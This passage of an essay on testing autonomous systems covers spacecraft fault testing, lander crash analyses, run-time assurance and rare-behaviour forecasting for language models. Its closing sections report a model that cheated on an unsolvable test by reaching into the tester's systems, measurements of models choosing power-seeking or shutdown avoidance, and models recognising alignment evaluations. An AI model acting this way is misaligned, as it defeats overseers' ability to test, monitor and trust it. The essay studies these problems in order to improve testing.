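Shimmin (2018), in a later paper with the same main title, reports that the Orion team had implemented sequential Monte Carlo together with search methods and genetic algorithms. According to the paper's summary, computing time fell by "many orders of magnitude" compared with ordinary Monte Carlo. That is plausible for very rare failures, since the six-stage example reduces the number of runs about 3,000-fold. But the summary gives neither the number of runs nor a failure probability, so it does not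 quantify Orion's safety. Genetic algorithms also change how often each scenario comes up, so an estimate based on them is valid only if the software corrects for this.

### Searching for failures on Dawn's testbed

A tester who just wants to find faults can ignore probabilities and look for the worst scenarios. In *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms* (2010), Barltrop, Clement and colleagues did this for the fault protection of Dawn, a NASA probe then on its way to the asteroid Vesta.

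A *genetic algorithm* starts with a random set of scenarios, scores them, and builds new ones from those that scored best. For Dawn, each scenario paired a mission phase with a fault to simulate during it. Scenarios scored higher if they produced signs of trouble, such as the spacecraft exceeding its resource limits. The algorithm chose each parent, a scenario used to build new ones, by picking a few scenarios at random and keeping the highest scorer. It then swapped parts between parents and made random changes. It also lowered the scores of scenarios that resembled many others, to keep the search from settling on a single problem.

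Each test took about two hours on the testbed, so Barltrop and colleagues used generations of only 15 scenarios. Before running a test, they used a planning program to check whether the spacecraft could get into the required situation. This check took tens of seconds and kept them from running tests for impossible cases.

The genetic algorithm was first tried on old results from Dawn. Dawn's engineers had already tested every case in a restricted set of scenarios, so the four worst were known. Over 1,000 repeated searches, the algorithm's first generation did no better than random selection because it was itself chosen at random, but after that the algorithm found the worst cases sooner.

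The new tests were less conclusive. The team had hoped to run at least 1,000 scenarios over three months but ran only 94 in two weeks, partly because a bug in the testbed kept stopping runs. The search found three apparent kinds of flaw. Two were mistakes in the scripts that evaluated the tests, which misjudged the downlink and were too strict about pointing near the Sun. The third involved violations of operating rules, which the team was still investigating.

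Barltrop and colleagues took the script errors as evidence that the search could find flaws. The errors also point to a weakness in the method. Because a search concentrates on whatever scores badly, one mistake in the test oracle can take up a large share of the tests. In a random sample, the same mistake would affect only the cases that happened to trigger it.

### Searching for the most likely failure

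*Adaptive stress testing* looks for likely failures, because the worst scenario may be so improbable that engineers don't need to worry about it. A program learns by trial and error to choose disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, that make the system fail.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to collision avoidance for ships. In the standard form they describe, the program's reward has three parts:

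- a bonus if the run ends in failure;
- a penalty if it ends without one, equal to how far the system was from failing;
- at every other step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance.

The penalty lets the program learn from near misses. The logarithms favour likely disturbances, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, a disturbance with a 10% probability followed by one with a 1% probability contributes log 0.1 + log 0.01 = log 0.001, which corresponds to a combined probability of 0.1%.

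An earlier version of the ship test controlled one other vessel and found only near-collisions, so Sitorus and colleagues added more vessels. To keep the movements realistic, they let a vessel choose a new waypoint only after it reached its current one, and the new waypoint had to bring it closer to its destination. They also gave the program a memory of earlier observations, because it had no access to the simulation's full internal state. They report that what the program learned carried over to different encounters and to another version of the collision-avoidance system.

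Ono and colleagues write that teams on past planetary missions relied on representative or extreme cases because fault responses were too varied to test exhaustively. They add that NASA centres including JPL are now exploring adversarial searches. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* recommends adaptive stress testing for early simulation studies, when each run takes few resources.

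Finding the most likely failure does not give the total probability of failure, which can be much higher. Suppose the most likely collision has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million. The total risk of collision is then about one in 1,000.

### When a search finds nothing

A failure found by any method proves that the system can fail. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because the zero-failure bound applies only to independent draws from a stated distribution, and each scenario in a search depends on the scores of earlier ones.

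Suppose a genetic algorithm starts with 15 scenarios drawn from the operational distribution, then runs 1,000 more without a failure. Only the first 15 were random draws, so the bound is about 18%, not the 0.3% that 1,015 random passes would give. The later generations might have concentrated on large pointing errors, while the danger was a battery fault with no warning sign in the scores. If that fault occurs in 5% of missions, the first 15 scenarios have a 46% chance of missing it, and the next 1,000 are not guaranteed to include it.

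A weighted sample can give an upper bound on the failure rate even when every run passes. If all 250 double-fault runs in the earlier importance-sampling example had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure given both faults would be about 1.2%. Both faults occur together in 1 of every 10,000 missions, so double faults would cause failure in at most about 1.2 missions per million. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 million runs, all passing, to reach the same bound. The calculation works because the testers knew how often the two faults occur together and drew all other conditions in those 250 runs at their true frequencies.

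Testers can also use a search to decide where to sample. If the search shows that thruster faults during a turn are dangerous, they can include more of these faults in a new random sample and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. They can include failures from the search itself in the estimate only if they know the probability with which the search chose each scenario.

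## Lander crashes in conditions the tests left out

Weighting can correct a sample for conditions that testers drew too often or too rarely, but not for conditions they never drew. Two landers crashed in conditions their tests had left out. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost Schiaparelli on Mars in October 2016, and the Japanese company ispace lost Hakuto-R Mission 1 on the Moon in April 2023. Both teams had simulated landings extensively, and the altimeter was working in both crashes.

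### Hakuto-R: a crater on the new route

The Hakuto-R lander calculated its altitude from its own measured motion and also measured its distance to the ground with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reports that the two figures agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km.

According to ispace's (2023) report on the crash, the measured altitude then rose sharply, and the gap between the measurement and the lander's own estimate became larger than the designers had expected. A software filter treated any gap of that size as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's readings from then on. The designers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder broke.

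The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, but it was still about 5 km up. At that speed, the rest of the descent would have taken well over an hour. The fuel ran out first, and the lander fell to the surface, hitting it at more than 100 metres per second. (The crater rim accounts for about 3 km of the 5 km error. ispace does not explain the rest.)

The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed it after the critical design review, the formal check of the detailed design, in February 2021. According to SpaceNews, the company's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, said the new site offered more to ispace and its customers. ispace concluded that its numerous landing simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. Another company, Draper, had written the software, but ispace accepted the blame because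 it had set the requirements.

It isn't clear how much time ispace had to repeat the tests. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the same briefing that ispace chose the site only a month before the December 2022 launch. ispace's report says only that the site changed after the review. The company announced the site on 17 November 2022 (ispace, 2022), so Mehta's month may be the time between the announcement and the launch. If the company chose the site soon after the review, it had well over a year to retest.

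A small sample would have been enough for retesting, because any approach along the planned route would have crossed the rim. A single simulated landing with an accurate map and the real filter would probably have revealed the problem.

### Schiaparelli: a parachute that pulled unevenly

Schiaparelli was a demonstration lander for a later Mars mission. It tracked its orientation by adding up the rotation that a sensor measured. Its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

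ESA then set up an independent inquiry. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, gives its account of the crash:

1. The opening parachute made the lander swing about 2.5 times per second. The rotation soon exceeded the fastest rate the sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a *saturation flag*.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at that maximum rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.
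3. The radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became an altitude of about −3.6 km.
4. The software detected that the radar and its own estimate disagreed. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible. It had no check for a wrong orientation or a negative altitude.
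5. Since the calculated altitude was below the limit for the final descent, the lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters. The negative altitude also met the condition for switching them off, so they stopped after three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

The inquiry's report does not state how long the saturation lasted, but ESA had earlier put it at about one second, in a passage reproduced in *Schiaparelli Incident Investigation* (Thomas, 2016). The project team had expected the saturation flag to stay up for only 15 milliseconds. An error of 165 degrees in one second implies an assumed rotation of roughly 165 degrees per second. At that rate, 15 milliseconds would have added only about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that if the flag had stayed up for only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded,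 and that nobody would have discovered the project's other mistakes.

#### What the simulations assumed

The team relied on a single simulator to verify the whole landing before the flight, and used it for Monte Carlo runs. At supersonic speeds, a parachute's open area is known to grow and shrink rapidly, which varies its pull on the lander. The simulator's parachute model left this effect out, and the inquiry found that the effect alone could explain the fast rotation. The model also assumed that the parachute's position as it opened depended on the lander's orientation, contrary to NASA's experience. When JPL simulated the same event after the crash with a more detailed model, a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit.

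More runs of the original simulator would not have fixed this. The parachute opened at an estimated Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, but the simulator wrongly predicted what would happen at that speed.

Some runs before the flight suggested that the lander could rotate at over 150 degrees per second, but the team did not investigate what would happen in slightly worse conditions. The hardware testbed could not have revealed the problem because it used a similarly simplified parachute and the testers had no way to feed simulated motion into its rotation sensor. ESA had also cancelled a drop test of the parachute, but that test would have been at subsonic speed, where the effect is much weaker.

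### Four kinds of error

A sample can misrepresent a mission in at least four ways, and the two crashes involved different ones:

| Error | Hakuto-R Mission 1 | Schiaparelli |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter is missing from the scenario space | Not established | Yes: how long the saturation flag stays up |
| A parameter's range is too narrow | Probably: changes in terrain height | Partly: the parachute line pulled at larger angles than expected |
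| The simulator omits an effect | Not established | Yes: the parachute's changing area |
| The mission changes after testing | Yes: a new landing site | Not among the causes the inquiry identified |

Hakuto-R gets a "probably" because the evidence is incomplete. Mehta writes that the simulations used real terrain data, which suggests that terrain was already a parameter but its values came from the wrong places. However, ispace's wording could also mean that the simulator represented terrain poorly.

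The landers followed opposite rules when the altimeter disagreed with the software's own estimate. Hakuto-R rejected the altimeter's reading, while Schiaparelli accepted it and combined it with a false orientation. Both rules allowed only for a faulty altimeter. Either rule could have looked safe in tests that simulated altimeter faults, so the testers also needed cases in which the altimeter was right and the estimate was wrong.

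Tolker-Nielsen recommends several protections against simulator errors. In a *worst-case analysis*, engineers measure how strongly each parameter affects the result, then test the worst values they expect in flight. They can also use a deliberately simple parachute model, which applies a force of varying strength and direction to the lander, to check that the software works during violent motion even if nobody can predict the exact motion. The inquiry also wanted other agencies to check the parachute model, and wanted the software to reject impossible results, such as a drop from 3.7 km to below ground within a second.

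These measures make a crash less likely but don't give a failure probability. A worst-case analysis also depends on engineers listing the right parameters. The duration of the saturation flag would not have been on the list, because the team did not regard saturation as a risk.

### How a valid bound can mislead

Suppose a lander fails half the time in dusty conditions and never otherwise. If 1% of the tests are dusty but 30% of real landings are, the failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% in testing and 0.30 × 0.5 = 15% in operation.

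The lander has about a 22% chance of passing 299 random tests in a row. If it does, the testers can state with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. It does fail less than 1% of the time in the conditions they sampled, but its real failure rate is 15%. The 5% risk of error accounts for an unlucky sample, but not for sampling from the wrong distribution.

A short calculation shows how wrong the bound can be. Let tᵢ be the share of tests in condition i, sᵢ the share of operations in that condition, and fᵢ the failure rate there. The failure rate in operation is then

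Σ sᵢ fᵢ = Σ (sᵢ ÷ tᵢ) × tᵢ fᵢ ≤ (largest sᵢ ÷ tᵢ) × Σ tᵢ fᵢ,

where the last sum is the failure rate in testing. Dust is 30 times as common in operation as in the tests, so a 1% bound from the tests supports a bound of only 30% in operation. If the tests leave a condition out completely, its tᵢ is zero and there is no bound at all. A sample of landings on a plain puts no limit on how often a lander will fail at a crater rim.

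Testers can reweight the results by sᵢ ÷ tᵢ, as in importance sampling, but they may have too few results to reweight. Of 299 random tests, only about three would be dusty. If all three passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in dust would still be 63%, so up to 19% of real landings could fail in dust. Reweighting also assumes that the system fails equally often in tests and in service under the same conditions, which may not be true if the system can tell when it is being tested.

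Testing each condition separately is safer because the testers don't need to know how common each one is. If the lander passes 299 random tests in dust and another 299 in clear air, the 1% bound on its failure rate holds for any mixture of the two. A mixture's failure rate can exceed 1% only if the rate in dust or in clear air does, and a lander with a rate that high would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests in that condition. But ten conditions would take 2,990 tests, and testing combinations of conditions would bring back state explosion. Testers also have to know which conditions matter, and a condition such as dust may change during a single landing.

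### A taxiing aircraft in bright and dark conditions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with changing conditions. It analyses TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

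TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Accuracy alone does not determine how often the aircraft would go off course, because a single wrong estimate may be harmless while several in a row may not. Watson and colleagues therefore took four more steps:

1. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which makes 15 states. A further error state represents an aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline or pointing more than 35 degrees away from it.
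2. For each state and lighting condition, they counted how often TaxiNet produced each possible estimate.
3. They combined these frequencies with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to get the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step.
4. They calculated the result of 20 steps in one lighting condition, then joined such stretches together.

The table gives the highest probability of an error over two stretches, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting near the centreline and pointing roughly along it:

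| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure comes from treating the lighting as a new random draw at every step. It is ten times the figure for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and just over half the figure for one that taxis only in the dark. If the limit were 35%, the aircraft would meet it on the pooled figure but far exceed it at night.

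The order of the conditions also matters. When Watson and colleagues allowed the aircraft to start less well aligned, the probability of an error rose to 57.0% with the dark stretch first, but only to 37.1% with the bright stretch first, probably because the aircraft can correct a poor start while TaxiNet performs well.

For a journey whose lighting nobody can predict, they derived a general bound. Suppose that from any acceptable mix of starting positions, the probability of an error in one stretch is at most ε, whatever the lighting. Suppose also that the aircraft that complete a stretch are again in an acceptable mix of positions. The probability of an error over k stretches, in any order, is then at most

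1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright stretches alone, ε can be as low as 1%, which gives a bound of just under 10% over ten stretches. When the lighting could be either, Watson and colleagues used an ε of 30.6%, which gives a bound of 52% for two stretches and 84% for five, too high to be of much practical use.

They advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because their model of the aircraft is coarse. The model assumes that TaxiNet's estimates depend only on the current state and lighting. A faded centreline that caused wrong estimates for many steps in a row would break that assumption. The method also treats light as either bright or dark, so it does not cover a gradual change at dusk.

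### Measuring which situations the tests covered

*Situation coverage* is the share of all possible situations that a set of tests has exercised. In principle, measuring it would show testers which conditions they had left out. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) checked whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

Researchers generated random road maps for a simple simulated car and classified each map by three distances, such as the distance from the start to the destination. With six levels for each distance, there were 6³ = 216 possible situations. One method ran the car on a map only if the map represented a situation not yet tested, while the other ran it on every map. In the same computing time, the first method covered about 80% of the situations and the second covered 36%.

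Both methods found all seven faults that Hawkins and Alexander had planted in the car's software. The average map revealed 5.05 faults with the first method and 4.50 with the second. In a further experiment, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found faults. The comparison may have been unfair to situation coverage, because the planted faults were easy to trigger and about a third of runs had an accident even without one. Hawkins and Alexander had also chosen the three distances mainly because they were easy to work with, and high coverage is not much use if the parameters are the wrong ones.

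A coverage measure can identify untested situations, but testers then have to decide what to do about them. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse vehicle with 16 possible situations, defined by four yes-or-no conditions: whether it is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is present. The researchers estimate how often the vehicle fails in each situation and how often it moves from one to another, then combine the figures using a model checker. In their example, the probability of failure in fewer than ten steps ranges from 11% to 44%, depending on the starting situation.

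Proma and colleagues assume that four of the 16 situations never came up in testing, and leave them out of the model. All four combine a doorway with an obstacle, so the model treats a blocked doorway as impossible, even though the hazard analysis had singled out doorways as critical. They acknowledge that this can omit rare but dangerous situations. Counting every untested situation as a certain failure would be more cautious.

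When there are too many situations to cover, testers can start with those that look most dangerous. Proma (2026) did this for a simulated drone in underground mines in *Targeting the Right Situations*. Experts' rules gave each situation a risk score. For example, dark and narrow tunnels scored high. Proma planted five faults in the drone's software, one at a time, and ran each version ten times. Tests in high-risk situations detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 12 of 50 for tests in randomly chosen situations.

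The difference is large, but Proma does not report how often the drone failed in the same tunnels without a planted fault, so the difficult conditions may have caused some of the 48 detections. The scores also depend on experts recognising a danger in advance.

A coverage measure that included changes in terrain height could have revealed the gap in Hakuto-R's tests. Measuring coverage would not have helped with Schiaparelli, because its simulations could have included a parachute opening at Mach 2 and still underestimated the lander's motion.

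### Retesting after every change

When a mission changes, its earlier tests may no longer represent it. The Remote Agent's team faced this problem when the experiment's six-day flight profile shrank to two days at the last minute. Repeating every test after every change is the safest policy, but it is impractical for most projects. Engineers usually repeat only the tests that the change might affect, and they can misjudge which those are. For example, they would expect a new landing site to change the terrain, but they might not realize that it could also make a filter for broken sensors reject a working one.

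After the first crash, ispace planned to improve the landing software and simulate a wider range of conditions. Its second lander crashed in June 2025 for a different reason. ispace (2025) found that the laser rangefinder gave its first valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. The company ruled out the landing software and found no sign of errors in installing the rangefinder. It concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated during the flight or never performed as well as expected.

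This rangefinder was a different model from the first lander's. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #228* that the supplier had discontinued the earlier model, which had measured the altitude correctly although the software ignored its readings. That success did not carry over to the replacement. ispace is now reconsidering its choice of landing sensors and expanding its tests, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen across its next two missions.

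## Testing learned controllers and language-model agents

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead of rules a programmer wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, a computer runs thousands to millions of simulations and adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to increase the reward it earns, for instance for aiming a sensor correctly. The result is a large set of numbers, so a tester cannot look up a threshold in a line of code.

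The zero-failure bound still applies to a learned controller, because it needs only random scenarios and a record of which runs passed. But testers lose most of the arguments based on structure, such as complete test suites and the rule that faults involve few parameters. Lin and Logsdon, in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a review from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, add that evidence about a learned model does not automatically extend to the whole system around it.

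### A neural network that points a satellite

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, from October 2026, describes the testing of one learned controller, from simulation to orbit. The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, roughly 10 × 20 × 30 cm. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The controller, a neural network, chose the target attitudes, and the satellite's ordinary control system turned the satellite towards them.

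| Stage | Real components | Tests | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-principles simulation | None | Thousands | Design problems, fixed as the team went along |
| Processor in the loop | Flight processor | 10 | Commands came too often for the satellite to settle between turns; an error in calculating the target attitudes |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight processor, a twin of the attitude control board, and reaction wheels | 8 | None singled out |
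| Orbit | All | One described in detail | Pointing requirement missed from about 1,250 seconds |

Between the simplest simulation and the flight processor, the team also ran a more detailed simulation of the satellite.

The ten processor tests exposed an error that thousands of runs of the simple simulation had missed, perhaps because that simulation bypassed the faulty calculation. The later stages provide very weak statistical evidence. Even if all eight hardware tests passed on the final version, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 31%.

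In orbit, the Sun drifted towards the assigned direction, and the network turned the sensor away to stay outside the 45-degree zone. This broke the pointing requirement but met the more important one. It was a mistake only if the Sun was at least 45 − 30 = 15 degrees from the assigned direction, because if it was any closer, no controller could have met both requirements.

The simulated attitude usually stayed within 5 degrees of the real one, with the largest differences just after big turns. However, the team ran this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. It shows that the simulators can reproduce a known flight, which is easier than predicting one.

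The team also tested a *watchdog*, a statistical model that uses activity inside the network to estimate whether the satellite will meet its requirements. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite missed the pointing requirement. The result is promising, but one flight isn't enough to establish how often the watchdog misses a problem or raises a false alarm.

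The count of passing runs restarts each time a network is retrained. A team that uploaded a new network every week and wanted a 1% bound on its failure rate would need 299 new failure-free runs every week. If satellites eventually train their own networks in orbit, there will be even less time for testing, and safety will depend heavily on monitoring the network during flight.

### Run-time assurance

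A *run-time assurance* system checks each command before the vehicle carries it out, and changes or replaces any that would break a safety rule. Earth Observing-1's lower software layers checked its planner's commands in much the same way. This approach suits learned controllers because the checker can be far simpler than the controller. Nobody can list everything a network might do, but a rule such as "at least 45 degrees from the Sun" can be checked with a single inequality.

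Some checkers switch to a backup controller when they predict a violation. Others make the smallest change to the command that keeps it within the rules. Both kinds have to act before the satellite reaches a limit, because it can't stop turning instantly.

Suppose the sensor is turning towards the Sun at v = 1 degree per second, and the backup can reduce this by a = 0.1 degrees per second every second. Stopping takes v² ÷ 2a = 5 degrees. If the checker also needs t = 1 second to react, it has to step in when the angle to the Sun falls to

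45 + v² ÷ 2a + vt = 51 degrees.

If the reaction wheels have worn and supply only half the expected turning force, stopping takes 10 degrees instead of 5. The sensor then ends up 40 degrees from the Sun, even though the checker worked as designed.

Besides verifying the inequality, engineers therefore need evidence that the backup manoeuvre works from every state in which it might take over, and that the checker runs fast enough on the flight processor. A complete test suite may be able to cover the logic of a small checker. An accurate attitude estimate is just as important. Schiaparelli's software wrongly estimated that the lander was almost upside down, and a checker using the same estimate would have checked every command against the wrong orientation.

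The checker's position in the control system limits what it can do. If it can change only the target attitudes, it can't directly enforce limits on turning force or speed, and it will tend to intervene unnecessarily. Constant intervention keeps the satellite safe but prevents it from doing its work.

A checker might seem to save a great deal of testing. If the network gives an unsafe command in at most 1% of missions, and the checker misses at most 1% of those, then at most 0.01% of missions end in a violation. Showing each 1% separately takes 299 passing runs, or 598 altogether, whereas showing 0.01% directly takes 29,956. (The combined claim carries up to a 10% risk of error, because either bound could be wrong.)

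The checker's 299 runs must contain unsafe commands of the kind the network actually gives. If those occur in 1% of missions, collecting 299 of them takes about 29,900 missions, and the saving disappears. Testers can provoke unsafe commands artificially, but they must then assume that the checker handles artificial commands as well as it handles real ones.

The published results from the CubeSat cover the network and the watchdog. The team has left a full analysis of its run-time assurance system to a later paper, so the flight isn't yet evidence that this system works.

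### Separating an agent's mistakes from impossible tasks

When a controller fails a randomly generated test, the test may have been impossible to pass. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes impossible tests from controller errors. AIProbe treats the program under test as a black box, so it works for both learned and hand-written software.

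AIProbe picks its tests by *Latin hypercube sampling*. Suppose a tester can run only four tests and wants to vary a battery's charge and the start time of an eclipse. The tester divides each range into four equal intervals and chooses the tests so that every interval appears exactly once. Four ordinary random draws would cover all four charge intervals only about 9% of the time. With ten parameters instead of two, four tests would still cover every interval of each parameter. But the method doesn't ensure that every combination of intervals is tested, and in this example it covers only 4 of the 16 pairs.

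AIProbe then gives each task to a separate planner, which searches for a safe sequence of actions in the same simulator. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe flags the task as infeasible.

Mehta and colleagues ran 10,000 tests per random seed. They also damaged each agent deliberately, for example by hiding part of what it normally observes. These are the averages for ten seeds:

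| Simulated system | Feasible tasks | Impossible tasks | Feasible tasks that the original agent failed | Feasible tasks that the agent with missing observations failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Three cooperating agents | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird, a video game | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

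The lava grid shows why the method is useful. The original agent failed 68% of its tests, but every failed task was impossible. Without the planner, a tester might have spent weeks trying to fix an agent that had made no mistakes.

In the aircraft tests, hiding the distance to the other aircraft more than halved the number of failures, because the damaged agent flew faster and covered more ground. A lower failure count in one set of tests therefore does not always mean a better controller. The counts also need some caution, since the paper reports an average of 54 failures for the original aircraft agent in one table and 483 in another without explaining the difference.

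Two older tools that mutate earlier tests found fewer distinct failures than AIProbe in four of five systems. Mehta and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to write tests that the agent would probably fail. For the aircraft, these tests produced about ten times as many failures as AIProbe, but the failures came from a region of the scenario space about one-eightieth the size. Neither AIProbe's tests nor GPT-4o's measure how often the agent would fail in service.

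AIProbe's weak point is its planner. In Flappy Bird the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, so most of them have no verdict. It can't handle simulators with random behaviour, which ruled out a fifth system, a walking robot. It also uses the same simulator as the agent, so any errors in the simulator affect both. Finally, the planner can try an action, see the result and go back, so some failures that AIProbe attributes to the agent may be ones that no agent could have avoided with the information it had at the time.

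An impossible task can still reveal how an agent behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once accidentally made a cybersecurity test unsolvable by misconfiguring it. UK AISI reports that the language model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own test systems. An oracle that recorded only "task not completed" would have missed this behavior, which was the most important result of the run.

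### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called *tokens*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but with 50,000 different tokens, about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of just 100 tokens are possible. A *language-model agent* uses such a model to carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser, and everything it encounters adds to the input.

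The output usually varies as well, because the software picks each token partly at random. The same request might produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. If testers try 1,000 requests once each and get no bad answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad answers is 0.3%. A million such requests could still produce up to about 3,000 bad answers within that bound.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each request. They estimate its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two requests may both have produced safe answers, although one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong and the other a 1 in a billion chance. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so those are the ones to forecast:

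1. Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the distribution that the model will face in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability p. For one specific answer, the model's own token probabilities give p directly. Otherwise, generate many answers and count the bad ones.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
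5. Extend the line to smaller shares. The worst request among 100,000 should be close to the level that only 1 request in 100,000 reaches.

The straight line is an assumption borrowed from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it keeps doing so, the forecast is:

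| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If a model looked safe in a test of 1,000 requests, there would probably still be one among the next million that produces a bad answer about once in every 15 attempts. The total risk can be high even if no single request is that dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

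#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the results with much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a simple bell curve to all the scores. Their average errors, converted from logarithms into factors, were roughly:

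| Quantity forecast | Extrapolating from the ten highest | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Although the average error was 50-fold, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten across all settings, and 86% were when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. Underestimates, which are the worse mistake for safety, made up 34% of the method's forecasts, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

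Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword. In a more realistic version, Jones and colleagues generated whole answers and searched them for the keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the keyword would appear in more than half of the answers to the worst request.

Jones and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of background instructions. When no instructions in the sample made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, the forecasts for the worst instructions were off by 14 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

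#### What the forecasts assume

The sample has to come from the same distribution as real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building it from past requests or a small trial release, but people who want dangerous answers will change their requests when the first ones fail. The ten highest scores also have to lie far enough into the tail for the line fitted to them to stay accurate when extended, and a line fitted to only ten points is uncertain. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues never extended the line by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas widely used models handle billions of requests a day.

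Testing agents takes much more time. If a task takes an hour, running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years on one machine. Jones and colleagues propose to stop repeating tasks that are clearly not among the ten worst, which would reduce the time needed. An agent's bad behaviour may also develop over hundreds of steps, and then somebody has to decide which of them count as the failure.

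### When a model recognises the test

The CubeSat's network received only measurements such as angles, and the same measurements always produced the same command. A language model, by contrast, can interpret the whole situation and may detect that a company looks invented or that an opportunity to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as the ability to distinguish tests from real use and adapt to the difference. It warns that this ability increasingly affects tests that observe only a model's outward behaviour.

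If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, the distribution mismatch is harder to fix than the ones that destroyed the two landers. Testers who left craters out of their scenarios can add them, but running more tests that the model recognises won't show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure.

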